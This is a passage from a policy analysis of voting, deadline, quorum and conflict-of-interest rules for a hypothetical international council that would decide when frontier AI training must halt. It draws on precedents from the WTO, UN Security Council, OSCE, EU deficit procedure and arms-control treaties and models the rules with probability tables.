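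The experts' proposal also raises the prior, from 10% to 31% if one system in ten has reached the trigger and the experts are right 80% of the time. If both kinds of error are equally serious, κ falls from 9 to 2.25. That is low enough for three supporters to be enough, provided members have some evidence of their own to check the experts' evidence against.

The default matters most when members abstain. The ordinary rule, which requires four yes votes, and the reversed rule, which lets a finding stand unless four members reject it, give identical results when everyone votes. With A and B opposed, 73.7% of true findings survive under either rule. If fear of A makes each of the other five members abstain 30% of the time, that share drops to 27.1% under the ordinary rule. Under the reversed rule it rises to 85.3%, because abstaining no longer helps A, but the share of false findings that stand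 also rises, from 0.7% to 12.1%.

Repeated proposals, like repeated votes, raise the chance that a false finding will eventually stand. If the experts resubmitted a false finding every month under the five-vote rule, it would have a 51% chance of standing at least once within a year. The treaty should require new evidence before the experts can propose a rejected finding again.

### Starving or capturing the experts

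When rejecting a finding takes five votes, the council still filters out most of the experts' mistakes. Under reverse consensus it filters out few, so the expert body effectively makes the finding. The next table shows the share of standing findings that are correct, assuming that one system in ten has reached the trigger and that A and B always vote to reject.

| What the expert body does | Five votes needed to reject | Seven votes needed to reject |
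|---|---|---|
| Proposes 80% of true findings and 2% of false ones | 99% | 87% |
| Proposes 80% of true findings and 20% of false ones | 88% | 40% |
| Proposes a finding every time, whatever the evidence | 64% | 14% |

Under reverse consensus, a rival of A's, or a group that wanted AI training stopped whatever the consequences, would therefore gain a lot by filling the expert body with its supporters. It would gain less under the five-vote rule, though more than a third of the findings that stood would still be wrong. A only needs to keep the experts from proposing findings, because the council then has nothing to reject and A wins under every rule in the table. A can do this by leaving seats empty, cutting the budget or withholding evidence.

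To avoid vacancies like those on the Appellate Body, a treaty could let experts stay in office until their successors arrive, or let the head of the secretariat fill any seat that has been vacant for 30 days. It could also reverse the vote on appointments, so that a nominee takes office unless five of the seven members object. Reversing the vote would make capture easier, because whoever nominates the experts would in practice choose them. Splitting nominations among several members or scientific academies would reduce that risk.

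Repairing the rules afterward is harder. Pan proposes that the WTO's General Council appoint judges by majority vote, and that it appoint fewer than seven to signal that this is an emergency repair. Members doubt that the vote would be legal, fear setting a precedent against consensus, and worry about losing leverage for other reforms. An AI treaty should include the emergency rule from the start, when no member yet knows which expert it will want to block.

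A large member could also obstruct the body through its funding. Pan notes that the United States might respond to a majority appointment by trying to block the court's budget. The WTO's founding agreement lets two thirds of members pass a budget, but in practice they have decided by consensus, and the United States is the largest single contributor. An AI council could automatically continue the previous year's budget until members agreed on a new one. That would not help if A stopped paying, so the expert body would also need a reserve, perhaps a year's costs paid in advance.

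A second body with the power to propose findings would make starvation harder. Suppose two expert bodies work independently, each proposing 80% of true findings and 20% of false ones, and either can act alone. Under the five-vote rule, with A and B opposed, the council would then find 90% of true triggers and raise a false alarm in 2.1% of other cases. If A shut down one body, detection would fall to 75% and false alarms to 1.2%. Under reverse consensus, adding the second body would increase false alarms much more, from 13% to 24%.

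Both bodies would still depend on companies in A and B for evidence. WTO panels may seek information from anyone, but under the rules a member only "should" respond promptly and fully, and panels need permission to reveal what they receive in confidence. An AI treaty could reverse this default too. If a company refused to let the experts test a system, the experts could propose a finding based on the refusal, and the company could defeat it by opening the system to testing. A would object that a company may have good security reasons to refuse, especially if some of the experts came from B. Letting the company choose its testers from an approved list would answer part of that objection, provided A could not keep the list empty.

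## Excluding the state whose developers are being judged

Under a reversed vote, A keeps its vote, but that vote counts for less. A treaty can instead remove A's vote whenever the council is judging a company from A. Courts have long applied the principle that no one should judge their own case. Treaties apply it less often, and several give the accused state a way to avoid it.

### A duty that members stopped observing

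Article 27(3) of the UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain in the Security Council. According to Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2014), this applies when a Council member is a party to a dispute and the decision is one of substance under Chapter VI or Article 52(3), which deal with peaceful settlement. Permanent and elected members have the same duty. It does not apply under Chapter VII, which covers sanctions and the use of force, so a permanent member can still veto those measures in its own case.

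Members observed the rule at first. Between 1946 and 1951 India abstained four times, Britain three times and Egypt once. One scholar counted 16 cases between 1952 and 1990 in which a party voted anyway. A rare later case of compliance came in 1960, when Argentina did not vote on its complaint that Israel had taken the Nazi fugitive Adolf Eichmann from its territory. When Russia vetoed a draft on its planned referendum in Crimea in 2014, no Council member argued that it should have abstained. Security Council Report suggests that the other permanent members may have been protecting their own freedom to vote. In November 2025 nine states outside the Council called on members to respect the rule, and no member joined them.

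A state would lose little by obeying Article 27(3) of the UN Charter, which requires a party to a dispute to abstain from Security Council votes under Chapter VI. Opinio Juris' *The Curious Article 27(3) of the UN Charter* (2008) points out that under this chapter the Council can do little more than urge the parties to settle. The rule probably failed because nobody enforces it. The Charter does not define a party to a dispute, and members can call the matter a "situation" instead. Chapter VI resolutions, unlike those under Chapter VII, also do not usually name their chapter, so a state can argue that the duty to abstain does not apply. An AI treaty should have the secretariat exclude the vote of the state whose developers are being judged, rather than rely on that state to abstain.

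The Charter's division between chapters may still be worth copying. As with the limited veto discussed earlier, A could vote on penalties but not on whether the threshold has been crossed.

### Consensus without the accused

The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe, now the OSCE, decides by consensus. In January 1992 its ministers agreed on an exception, known as consensus minus one, for "clear, gross and uncorrected violations" of its commitments. The other members could act without the offending state's consent, but only by taking political steps outside that state's territory (CSCE, 1992).

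Members used the exception that May against Yugoslavia, by then reduced to Serbia and Montenegro, over the war in Bosnia. At first Yugoslavia lost only its say in decisions about the crisis. Perry (1998) recounts in *The OSCE suspension of the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia* that the others barred it from all meetings in July. Yugoslavia protested in a letter to the United Nations that it was losing its right to take part in decisions about its own present or former territory. It did not return until November 2000. According to the OSCE's *Serbia and Montenegro suspended as a participating State*, members have not used the exception since.

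Consensus minus one works only against a state with no ally willing to object. Belarus, for example, could block the rule's use against Russia. In the example council, if a finding against A needed the support of all six other members and each judged the evidence correctly 80% of the time, they would agree on a true trigger only 26% of the time, and never if B protected A.

Article 7 of the EU treaty has the same weakness. The EU can suspend a member's voting rights for breaching its basic values, but only after the heads of government of all the other members, excluding the accused, agree that the breach is serious and persistent. Abstentions do not block that decision, so an ally who wants to block it has to vote no openly. The older text published by Lexaris already contained this rule on abstentions. The governments of Poland and Hungary, which both faced Article 7 proceedings from 2018,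 still promised to protect each other, and neither case reached that vote while both were in office.

### France and Germany in November 2003

A qualified majority should be safer than unanimity, since one ally of the excluded state cannot block it alone. But a large ally that is also being judged can still help block a decision, as happened under the EU's deficit rules.

EU members had agreed to keep their budget deficits below 3% of national income, and by 2003 France and Germany had both exceeded the limit. The European Commission recommended each step against them, and finance ministers then voted on it. Under the treaty article quoted in the European Court of Justice's *Commission v Council* (2004), a state could vote on the first decision, which was whether it had an excessive deficit. Its votes were excluded only from the later steps, which needed two thirds of the remaining weighted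 votes. The present EU treaty excludes the state from the first decision too, and an AI treaty should state that the exclusion covers the finding that a threshold has been crossed.

The ministers had already acted against each country separately. In June 2003 they told France to correct its deficit by 2004, and only the Netherlands and Denmark voted against the text, according to Agence Europe's *France to improve budgetary situation as of 2003* (2003). Early in November euro-area ministers postponed the next step against France until November 25, by which time Germany would have joined it in the procedure, according to the full title of Agence Europe's *Postponement until 25 November of decision on French excessive deficit* (2003). Only the Netherlands, Austria and Finland opposed the delay.

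On November 25 the Commission asked the ministers to decide that France had taken no effective action. The proposal got 37 of 77 votes and needed 52, according to the weights in CVCE's *Evolution of the vote by qualified majority within the Council*. The Commission then asked them to give France formal notice to cut its deficit, the last step before sanctions. Only euro countries could vote on the notice, and it failed too. The ministers instead adopted a text that suspended the case in return for French promises. The table combines the weights with the voting record of the Council of the European Union (2003).

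| Euro countries voting on France | Combined votes | Formal notice | Suspending the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, Netherlands, Austria, Finland | 20 | For | Did not support |
| Belgium, Greece | 10 | For | For |
| Germany, Italy, Portugal, Ireland, Luxembourg | 30 | Did not support | For |
| Total in favor (40 of 60 needed) | | 30 | 40 |

The vote on Germany had the same result, with France casting ten votes in place of Germany's ten. Neither country could vote in its own case, but each voted in the other's. Germany's votes decided the French case. If Germany had supported the notice instead of the suspension, the notice would have passed with exactly 40 votes and the suspension would have failed with 30.

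Neither text would have passed even if Germany and France had been excluded from both cases, because neither would have reached the 34 votes needed out of the remaining 50. The notice would have passed only if Italy had also lost its vote, which would have lowered the requirement to 27 of 40. A US diplomatic cable, published by Scoop as *The EU Stability and Growth Pact*, reported that Italy expected its own deficit to be close to the limit the following year and attributed its support for the other two to self-interest. Dutzler and Hable (2005), in *The European Court of Justice and the Stability and Growth Pact*, likewise blame the failure on the accused states and those that might be next backing each other.

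According to the cable, German officials resented being grouped with France, which they thought had been disdainful of the rules. Linking the two cases still mattered. An official close to the process said the Commission assumed Germany would support France anyway. Germany then did most of the talking, which let France appear flexible.

Germany also had a reasonable case. The Commission had accepted its measures in May, before growth fell short of the forecasts, and the ministers' text gave both countries until 2005, as the Commission had proposed. The ministers' and the Commission's demands for 2004 differed by only 0.2% of national income. The episode is therefore good evidence that accused states will support each other, but weaker evidence that they escaped a deserved penalty.

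The Commission went to court, and in July 2004 the judges held that neither a failed vote nor a missed deadline produces a decision that can be annulled. But they annulled the texts suspending the two cases, because the ministers had changed their earlier recommendations without a new proposal from the Commission, used the wrong voting rule, and made the next step depend on the two countries' own promises. King (2004) noted that week, in *Commission go-slow over budget deficits*, that the ruling still appeared to leave ministers free to ignore the Commission. The EU dealt with part of this problem in 2011, when it reversed the voting rule for fines.

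An AI council that cannot agree on a finding will be tempted to adopt the same kind of substitute, perhaps a resolution that postpones the question as long as A's company promises to be careful. The yes-or-no vote on fixed wording suggested earlier would prevent this.

### Excluding both A and B

If A and B lose their votes, C, D, E, F and G decide. As before, each member that judges the evidence is right 80% of the time.

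| Who votes | Votes required | True trigger found | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven, on the evidence | 4 | 0.967 | 0.033 |
| All seven, with A and B always voting no | 4 | 0.737 | 0.007 |
| The other five | 3 | 0.942 | 0.058 |
| The other five | 4 | 0.737 | 0.007 |

Requiring three of five votes detects almost as many true triggers as an honest council of seven, but produces more false alarms. Three votes are best when the cost ratio κ is between 0.25 and 4, and four are best when it is between 4 and 64. In the full council, four and five votes were best for these same ranges.

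The second and fourth rows are identical because excluding a member that would always have voted no doesn't change the result if the number of yes votes required stays the same. Excluding A and B therefore has no effect unless that number also falls.

### Excluding only A

A would object less to losing its vote if B lost its vote too, but B may argue that it has not been accused. If only A is excluded, six members remain, so a majority is four votes.

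| How B votes in A's case | True trigger found | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| On the evidence | 0.901 | 0.017 |
| Always to protect A | 0.737 | 0.007 |
| Always against A | 0.942 | 0.058 |

The last two rows match the two rules for a council of five. A biased B in effect chooses whether the other five need three votes or four. Its vote changes the result when exactly three of them support the finding. This happens in 20% of cases when the trigger is real and 5% when it is not.

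Like Italy, B might want to protect A because B could be judged next, or it might want to vote against A to stop a rival. Suppose a halt would apply only to the company in A, and B would gain 5 units from it but lose 10 from a halt of its own. B should protect A if a finding against A would raise the chance of a later finding against B by more than 50 percentage points. That is plausible if B's best system is a few months behind A's and the evidence would be similar. If B is years behind, it will prefer to vote against A.

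This calculation would change if the halt covered every member. B would also have to stop, whichever company reached the trigger first, so it would be voting on its own case. A drafter who chooses a general halt should exclude every leading developer state from the vote that starts it.

Excluding only the accused state works worst when two proposed findings arrive together, as they did in the EU. If accused states A and B each vote no in the other's case, the council makes each true finding with probability 0.737. If the cases are independent, it makes both 54% of the time, compared with 89% if neither state could vote in either case and three votes from the other five states were enough. A state facing a proposed finding should therefore not vote in other states' cases until its own case is decided. The council should also have no power to postpone one case in order to hear it alongside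 another.

Excluding the state whose developers are being judged creates a new opportunity for abuse. If any member could propose a finding, one state could accuse another simply to remove its vote. A state should therefore lose its vote only when the expert body proposes the finding. If the treaty does let members bring cases, the accuser should lose its vote too. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, neither state votes on whether to stop an inspection that one has demanded of the other.

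### Recalculating the required majority

Existing rules differ on whether excluding a member lowers the number of votes required. The Security Council still needs nine votes when a party to a dispute abstains, so abstaining has the same effect as voting no, except that a permanent member loses its veto. The EU's deficit procedure required two thirds of the remaining votes. An AI council should follow the EU, although rounding makes the effect uneven in a group of seven.

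| Members excluded | Voters left | More than half | Two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| A | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| A and B | 5 | 3 | 4 |

If A would have voted no, excluding A alone does not change the result under a simple majority, because the other members still need four votes. Under a two-thirds rule, excluding A raises the detection rate from 0.655 to 0.901.

Recalculating the majority is politically difficult because it would let three of the seven states stop training in the two most powerful. Those two governments will object on that ground, even if the treaty describes the vote as a majority of the members with no stake in the result. The drafter could require at least three yes votes, so that one or two states could never make a finding on their own if more members were excluded.

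Excluding only one large member is much riskier when votes are weighted. In the earlier example, A had 40 votes, B had 25 and the other five members had 7 each. Without A and B, only 35 votes remain, so a fixed requirement of 51 could never be met. Without A alone, 60 remain and a majority is 31. B could then pass a finding with any one small member, while the small members would need all five of their votes to pass one without B. The council would raise a false alarm 67% of the time if B always voted for a finding against A, and would detect only 33% of true triggers if B always voted against one. A council with such weights should exclude both large members or neither, or give each remaining member one vote in these cases.

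### Who has an interest in the result

The Security Council's experience with "party to a dispute" suggests that a general phrase such as "interested state" would lead to repeated argument. AI companies also have ties to many countries. A company from state A might have its main competitor in B and train its next model in a data center in C, on chips made in D. A state investment fund in E might own part of the company, and F's hospitals and tax office might depend on its current model. Among states A to G, only G would have no special connection to the company.

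Excluding A, C, D, E and F would leave only B and G. If both had to agree and both judged honestly, they would find 64% of true triggers. But B is the rival, and if it always voted yes, G would decide alone and be wrong one time in five. A strict rule against interested voters could therefore produce a worse decision than a looser one, so the treaty has to distinguish large interests from small ones.

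| Link to the company | What a finding could cost the state | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| Home of the developer | Its lead in AI, tax revenue and investors' wealth | No vote |
| Host of the data center | Jobs, revenue and the task of shutting down the run | No vote if the run in question is there |
| Chip supplier | Lost sales | Votes, unless the company buys more than a set share of its chip exports |
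| Investor | The value of a stake held by the government | No vote above a set stake |
| Dependent customer | Later access to better models | Votes after declaring the dependence |
| Home of a close rival | Nothing, or a gain, if the halt covers only the accused | No vote if its own case is pending or the halt is general |

The home state has the clearest interest, but the treaty needs to define "home", because a company could move its registered office to G and keep its laboratories in A. The treaty should count both the state where the company is registered and the state where its management and research staff work, and exclude both if they differ.

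Customers are the hardest group to judge. Almost every government will use AI from A or B, so excluding customers would leave almost no one on the council. They also have less at stake than it seems, because they could keep using their existing models if training were halted. F may still fear that A will cut off its access in retaliation for its vote, but the council should protect F from retaliation rather than exclude it.

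Private investment raises a similar problem. Pension funds in all seven states may own shares in the company, and nobody could sensibly decide which of those states to exclude. Excluding only states whose governments directly own more than a set stake is easier to check, but it would miss a government that wants to protect its citizens' savings.

If the council applied these tests by vote, state A would contest its exclusion before contesting the finding, much as permanent members of the UN Security Council once used the veto to decide what they could veto. The secretariat could instead publish a list of each large developer's ties every year, before anyone knows which company will reach the trigger. A state could ask a panel of judges to correct the list, but only until the experts propose a finding.

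### Speaking without a vote

The usual objection to exclusion is that it removes the voters who know most. A's government can question its companies, employs many of the best specialists and may have run its own tests on the system. The other five states would judge the system largely without such inside knowledge.

But the council needs A's knowledge more than its vote, and A can share what it knows without voting. The EU's deficit procedure required ministers to consider the accused state's observations before deciding that a deficit was excessive. Suppose A's evidence and answers raised the accuracy of each of the five voting members from 80% to 85%. Under the three-vote rule, they would then detect 97.3% of true triggers, with a false-alarm rate of 2.7%, which is slightly better than all seven members voting honestly at 80% accuracy.

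A could also mislead the voting members when it speaks. If its presentation lowered each member's accuracy to 75%, detection would fall to 89.6% and false alarms would rise to 10.4%. A safer procedure would have A give its evidence to the expert body in advance, answer the council's questions and leave before members discuss their votes. If B also loses its vote, it should have the same right to speak, since it has the skill and the motive to find errors in A's account.

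Removing the accused state from the organisation goes too far. After its suspension from what is now the OSCE in July 1992, Yugoslavia could still receive and circulate documents, but its seat stayed empty. Perry reports the complaint that other members were criticising an empty chair. The suspension also complicated access. In 1998 the OSCE wanted its missions back in Kosovo, Sandjak and Vojvodina before it would consider lifting the suspension, while Yugoslavia offered to admit them only after it was lifted. An AI council would need inspectors inside A's data centers, and a state that has lost its seat has less reason to let them in. Exclusion should therefore last for one vote, with A keeping its seat, its right to speak and its vote on everything else. This does not settle whether A would obey a finding it could not vote on.

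## Setting deadlines, silence procedures and quorums

Taking away A's vote achieves little if the council never votes. If training continues in the meantime, A gains from every postponement. It can delay the vote without disputing the evidence by requesting another round of tests or more time to read the file.

A deadline is effective only if the treaty also specifies what happens when it passes without a decision. In the EU's deficit cases, ministers could let a deadline pass and leave the Commission with no decision to challenge.

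### How far AI moves during a procedure

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by *time horizon*. This is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on a set of largely software tasks. If that continues, the horizon grows during a procedure of *t* months by a factor of

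$$2^{\,t/3.6}$$

| Length of procedure | Example | Growth in time horizon at this pace |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | An emergency limit in the MIRI draft | 1.2 times |
| 60 days | The wait before Intelsat's voting rule loosened | 1.5 times |
| 9 months | The longest time allowed for a WTO panel report | 5.7 times |
| 1 year | One annual meeting to the next | 10 times |
| 3 years | The IAEA's first finding against Iran | About 1,000 times |

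These figures describe the best public models, which may differ from the system the council is judging, and a model with twice the time horizon is not necessarily twice as dangerous. The trend looks solid. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people need for each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The horizon would then grow 8 to 13 times longer in a year.

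The horizons are less certain than the trend. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is 4.3 months of progress at the current pace. If the trigger were a horizon of 200 hours, the experts could report it four months early or late, before voting began. Cutting the procedure from 60 days to ten would save only 50 days, which is less than that error, so a drafter should not shorten the procedure by measuring less carefully.

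A deadline set in days also allows more capability growth as AI progress speeds up. In November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI is accelerating research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's central estimate as capabilities advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. If the doubling time fell from 3.6 months to 1.8, the horizon would grow by a factor of 2.1 during a 60-day procedure, instead of 1.5. The treaty could instead set the deadline at a quarter of the latest published doubling time, so the deadline would now be 27 days. The horizon would then grow by about 19% during any procedure, however fast AI was advancing.

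### Two clocks for an inspection

Two arms-control treaties set deadlines of hours or days for deciding whether to inspect a suspected site, but one requires opponents of the inspection to win a vote in that time, while the other requires its supporters to.

Under *Article IX* of the Chemical Weapons Convention, as published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, any member can demand a *challenge inspection* of any site in another member's territory. The accusing state sends its request to the Executive Council and the Director-General at the same time, and preparations begin once the Director-General has checked that the request is complete. The Council then has twelve hours to stop the inspection, which it can do only if three quarters of all its members consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accusing state nor the accused state takes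 part in that decision, and the Council's discussions may not delay the inspectors.

The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team lands. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, it must then bring the inspectors to the edge of the site within 36 hours and let them inside within 108.

Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, supporters of an inspection must win at least 30 votes on the 51-member Executive Council. The Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996) sets out the deadlines. The Director-General tells the accused state about a request within six hours, and that state has 72 hours to explain itself. The Council must decide within 96 hours of the request. If fewer than 30 members vote yes, preparations stop. Otherwise, the inspectors arrive no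 later than six days after the request.

| | Chemical weapons | Nuclear tests |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the Executive Council | 41 | 51 |
| Votes needed | 31 to stop the inspection | 30 to approve it |
| Time to collect them | 12 hours | 96 hours |
| Effect of an absence or abstention | Helps the inspection | Helps the accused state |
| Accuser and accused | Excluded from the decision | May speak but not vote |

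Suppose the accuser and the accused both sit on the Council. Under the chemical weapons rule, nine of the other 39 members can ensure that an inspection goes ahead by not voting against it. Under the test ban rule, 20 of the other 49 can block an inspection by not voting for it.

Once an inspection under the test ban has begun, it continues by default. The inspectors send a progress report within 25 days of approval, and they carry on unless a majority of all 51 members votes within 72 hours to stop them. Opponents could have prevented the inspection if 22 members had withheld their votes, but they need 26 votes to end it. Drilling for evidence still needs fresh approval from a majority of all members.

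The 30-vote requirement was a compromise between the United States and China. According to a history of the negotiations by the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, the United States wanted a "red light" rule, under which inspections would go ahead unless a majority stopped them. It argued that political wrangling would give a violator time to destroy evidence. China and several others feared harassment and spying, and wanted a "green light" rule, under which two thirds or three quarters of the Council would have to approve an inspection. The chair proposed a green light by simple majority, or 26 votes. China said it could not sign on those terms, and the United States eventually accepted 30. In return for the slower green-light rule, the treaty kept a strict timetable.

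Australia had suggested that the default depend on the source of the evidence. A request based on data from the treaty's monitoring stations would go ahead unless two thirds of the Council objected, while one based only on national intelligence would need two thirds in favor. An AI council could make the same distinction, using a red light for concerns raised by its own experts and a green light for accusations from B's intelligence services.

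### Why neither clause has worked yet

No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of breaking the convention but did not ask for one. In April 2018 it joined Britain and France in striking Syrian chemical weapons sites. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) cites Paul Walker of the environmental group Green Cross International, who asked why a government with enough intelligence to choose targets had not sent inspectors first.

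The procedure itself suggests some answers. The accuser has to submit the information behind its suspicion, which may expose its sources. It also risks making the accused state look innocent if inspectors find nothing. The accused has at least five days to clean up between the first notice and the deadline for access. Inspectors can check vehicles leaving the site, but not people or their private cars. That gap is tolerable for tanks of chemicals, but someone could carry an AI model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) off the site on a storage drive.

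Governments also have quieter ways to raise a concern, and each year without a request makes the next one look more hostile. The red light rule therefore solved the problem of an obstructive Council but still relied on one state being willing to make the accusation. In an AI treaty, the expert body should also be able to start the timed procedure. Routine visits to large data centers would make any single visit less insulting.

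The test ban's inspection rule has never been available because the treaty takes effect only after 44 named states have ratified it, so any one of them can block it. VCDNP (2026), a disarmament research centre in Vienna, lists nine that have not ratified: China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States, which have signed, and India, North Korea and Pakistan, which have not. Russia had ratified the treaty but withdrew its ratification in 2023, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The treaty was still not in effect in September 2026, thirty years after it was signed, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. China signed because of the concession on 30 votes, but neither China nor the United States has ratified the treaty.

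The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has not entered into force, but its monitoring network is already operating. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation reports that the network's more than 300 stations have detected all six North Korean nuclear tests. States could likewise set up and fund an expert body on AI before they agree on a council's voting rule.

Neither rule can be copied into a council of seven. If B accuses A and neither votes, five members remain. Three quarters of all seven members is six, so the remaining five could never stop an inspection. The share the test ban requires for approval, applied to all seven, rounds up to five, so every remaining member would have to approve. The thresholds should count only members allowed to vote. If stopping an inspection then takes four of five votes, and each member is right 80% of the time, 99% of justified inspections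 and 26% of unjustified ones go ahead. If approving one takes three of five, the figures are 94% and 6%. An unnecessary inspection does far less harm than an unnecessary halt, so a red light makes sense for inspections even where the finding needs a green light.

### When silence counts as agreement

Under a *silence procedure*, the chair circulates a text with a deadline, and members adopt it by not objecting in time. NATO decides by consensus and uses silence to avoid holding a meeting on every text. An ally that disagrees "breaks silence", and the text goes back to negotiation.

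In February 2003, NATO's secretary general put a decision to begin planning Turkey's defence in case of war in Iraq under a silence procedure. France and Belgium broke the silence, with German support, because they thought planning would imply that war was inevitable. The allies agreed six days later, after moving the question to NATO's Defence Planning Committee, where France had no seat. Most organisations can't move a decision to a body that excludes an objector.

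The UN General Assembly tried the procedure on a larger scale when the pandemic stopped its meetings in March 2020. Members let its president circulate draft resolutions under a silence period of at least 72 hours. A text calling for global solidarity against the virus passed in early April, but a rival Russian draft failed after several Western states and neighbors of Russia objected. In June, Britain broke silence on behalf of six countries over a phrase in the UN's anniversary declaration that resembled a Chinese political slogan, and negotiators rewrote it. Once members could vote again in September, they adopted a broad resolution on the pandemic by 169 votes to two, although either opponent, the United States or Israel, could have blocked it under the silence procedure.

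A silence procedure is therefore consensus with a time limit. It stops slow or uninterested members from delaying a decision, but a single opponent can still block it. If the treaty required this procedure for a finding, A could block the finding with one letter of objection.

The procedure for handling objections matters more than the length of the silence period. Under the test ban treaty, technical changes, such as moving a monitoring station, are approved if no member objects within 90 days. One objection sends the proposal to the conference of all members, which can adopt it by a two-thirds vote if consensus fails. But the conference normally meets once a year, so an objection could delay a change for many months. An AI treaty could use a silence procedure to approve new versions of a capability test, provided that any objection led to a vote within a few days.

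Shipping uses a silence procedure that a single objector cannot block. The International Maritime Organization, the UN agency that regulates shipping, used to need explicit acceptance from two thirds of governments for each amendment to its main safety treaty. Governments were slow to respond, and a series of amendments from the 1960s and early 1970s never took effect. The 1974 treaty on Safety of Life at Sea introduced *tacit acceptance* for most technical rules. Once members adopt an amendment by a two-thirds vote, it takes effect on a set date unless objections come from more than a third of governments, or from governments whose fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage.

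In the example council, more than a third means three members, so A and B could not block a technical change by themselves. Copying the tonnage test would be a mistake, because its obvious equivalent is computing power, and A has 75% of that and could block every change alone. Tacit acceptance also lets objectors ignore the amendment, so it has the same drawback for a halt as the opt-out in the Stockholm Convention.

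This procedure is also slow by AI standards. Governments normally have at least a year to object, and the amendment takes effect six months later. Over 18 months, the time horizon would double five times, a 32-fold increase. A council that has to update its tests for new systems would need an objection period of weeks.

### Members who stay away

A *quorum* is the number of members that must be present or voting for a decision to be valid. It stops a handful of members from deciding for everyone, but lets opponents prevent a vote by leaving. Supporters of whaling did this at the International Whaling Commission in 2011 and 2022 to avoid votes on a whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic.

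Suppose C, D and E support a finding, A and B oppose it, F attends but abstains, and G's delegate is absent. The result depends on which members the rule counts.

| A finding needs more than half of | Members counted | Yes votes needed | Result with three yes votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The votes cast | 5 | 3 | Passes |
| The members present | 6 | 4 | Fails |
| All members | 7 | 4 | Fails |

Now suppose the council counts only votes cast and has a quorum of five members present. If A and B stay and vote no, they lose by three to two. If they walk out, only four members remain and the council cannot vote. A quorum of *Q* out of *n* members creates an extra blocking minority of *n* − *Q* + 1 absent members, which is three here. G counts towards it whatever the reason for its absence.

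The test ban treaty counts votes differently in its conference and its Executive Council. In the text published by the CTBTO, the organisation that would run the treaty, a majority of members is a quorum for the conference, which decides matters of substance by two thirds of those "present and voting". Tonga became the 179th state to ratify in July 2026, according to CTBTO's *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026). With 179 members, 90 could hold a meeting, and 60 could decide a matter of substance if all 90 voted, or fewer if some abstained. The Executive Council needs two thirds of all its members for most matters of substance, so 34 of the 51 must vote yes.

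If the required share of yes votes is calculated from all members, a quorum is unnecessary, since four yes votes already require four members to take part. But absences and abstentions then have the same effect as no votes. Counting only the votes cast avoids this. Opponents who boycott a vote under that rule may regret it, as the Soviet Union did in 1950, when the Security Council backed South Korea's defense while the Soviet seat was empty.

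For findings, the better rule is probably to count only votes cast, require no quorum, and set the minimum number of yes votes suggested earlier. Members should be able to vote remotely until a fixed hour. The secretariat would then count the votes received, so a walkout or canceled flight could not postpone the result.

### Halting while the council decides

Even a council that acts quickly needs time to read the evidence, and a company in A could finish its training run before the vote. A *provisional halt* would stop the run as soon as the experts report and last until the council votes.

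Whether this is worthwhile depends on how likely the report is to be right. Let π be the probability that the system has reached the trigger, *m* the harm from each further day of training if it has, and *c* the cost of each day's halt if it has not. Ignoring the cost of restarting, a provisional halt pays if

$$\pi m > (1-\pi)\,c$$

If any member could start one by making an accusation, and one system in ten had reached the trigger, *m* would have to be more than nine times *c*. If only the experts can start one, their report raises π to 31%, as in the earlier example, and *m* has to be more than 2.25 times *c*.

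The length of the deliberation cancels out of this formula, but it affects the quality of the decision. Suppose each member is right 65% of the time after four days and 80% after 27 days, once the experts have answered their questions. Under the four-vote rule, waiting raises detection from 80% to 97% and cuts false alarms from 20% to 3%. Without a provisional halt, training also continues for those 23 extra days. If the two errors are equally harmful, waiting is still better as long as a miss does more harm than about 43 days of training past the trigger. That seems likely, since the council might not reconsider a rejected finding for months. A provisional halt lets the council take the full 27 days without letting training continue.

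Extra time helps only if new evidence arrives. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators had unusually good access but found that much of the sensitive evidence supported several interpretations. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence the evaluators considered most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Council members who received only the public version might learn little even from a year of deliberation. A should therefore have to supply its evidence within days, as the accused state must under the test ban, and the vote should go ahead on the fixed date even if A does not comply.

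A provisional halt also reverses who gains from delay. While A's company is idle, A wants a quick vote and B may ask for more tests. The halt should therefore expire on the date of the vote unless the council makes a finding. If members could extend it, B would have the same reason to keep asking for time that A had before the halt. It also should not expire before the vote, because A could then just wait for it to end.

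One wrong report each quarter, with a 27-day halt after each, would stop training for 108 days a year. The treaty could limit the damage by stopping only the run named in the report and requiring new evidence before the experts could stop it again. It could also let training continue but forbid the company from using the resulting model in its own research, an extension of the 14-day wait that Anthropic already observes. That would burden A less, but inspectors would find it harder to verify than a halt, when they need only check that the data center is idle.

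## Protecting the vote from bribes and threats

The 27 days that members need to study the evidence also give A time to approach them individually. A could offer aid, chips or access to its best models in return for a no vote, or threaten to withdraw what a member already has. B could do the same to win a finding against A.

### What a vote costs

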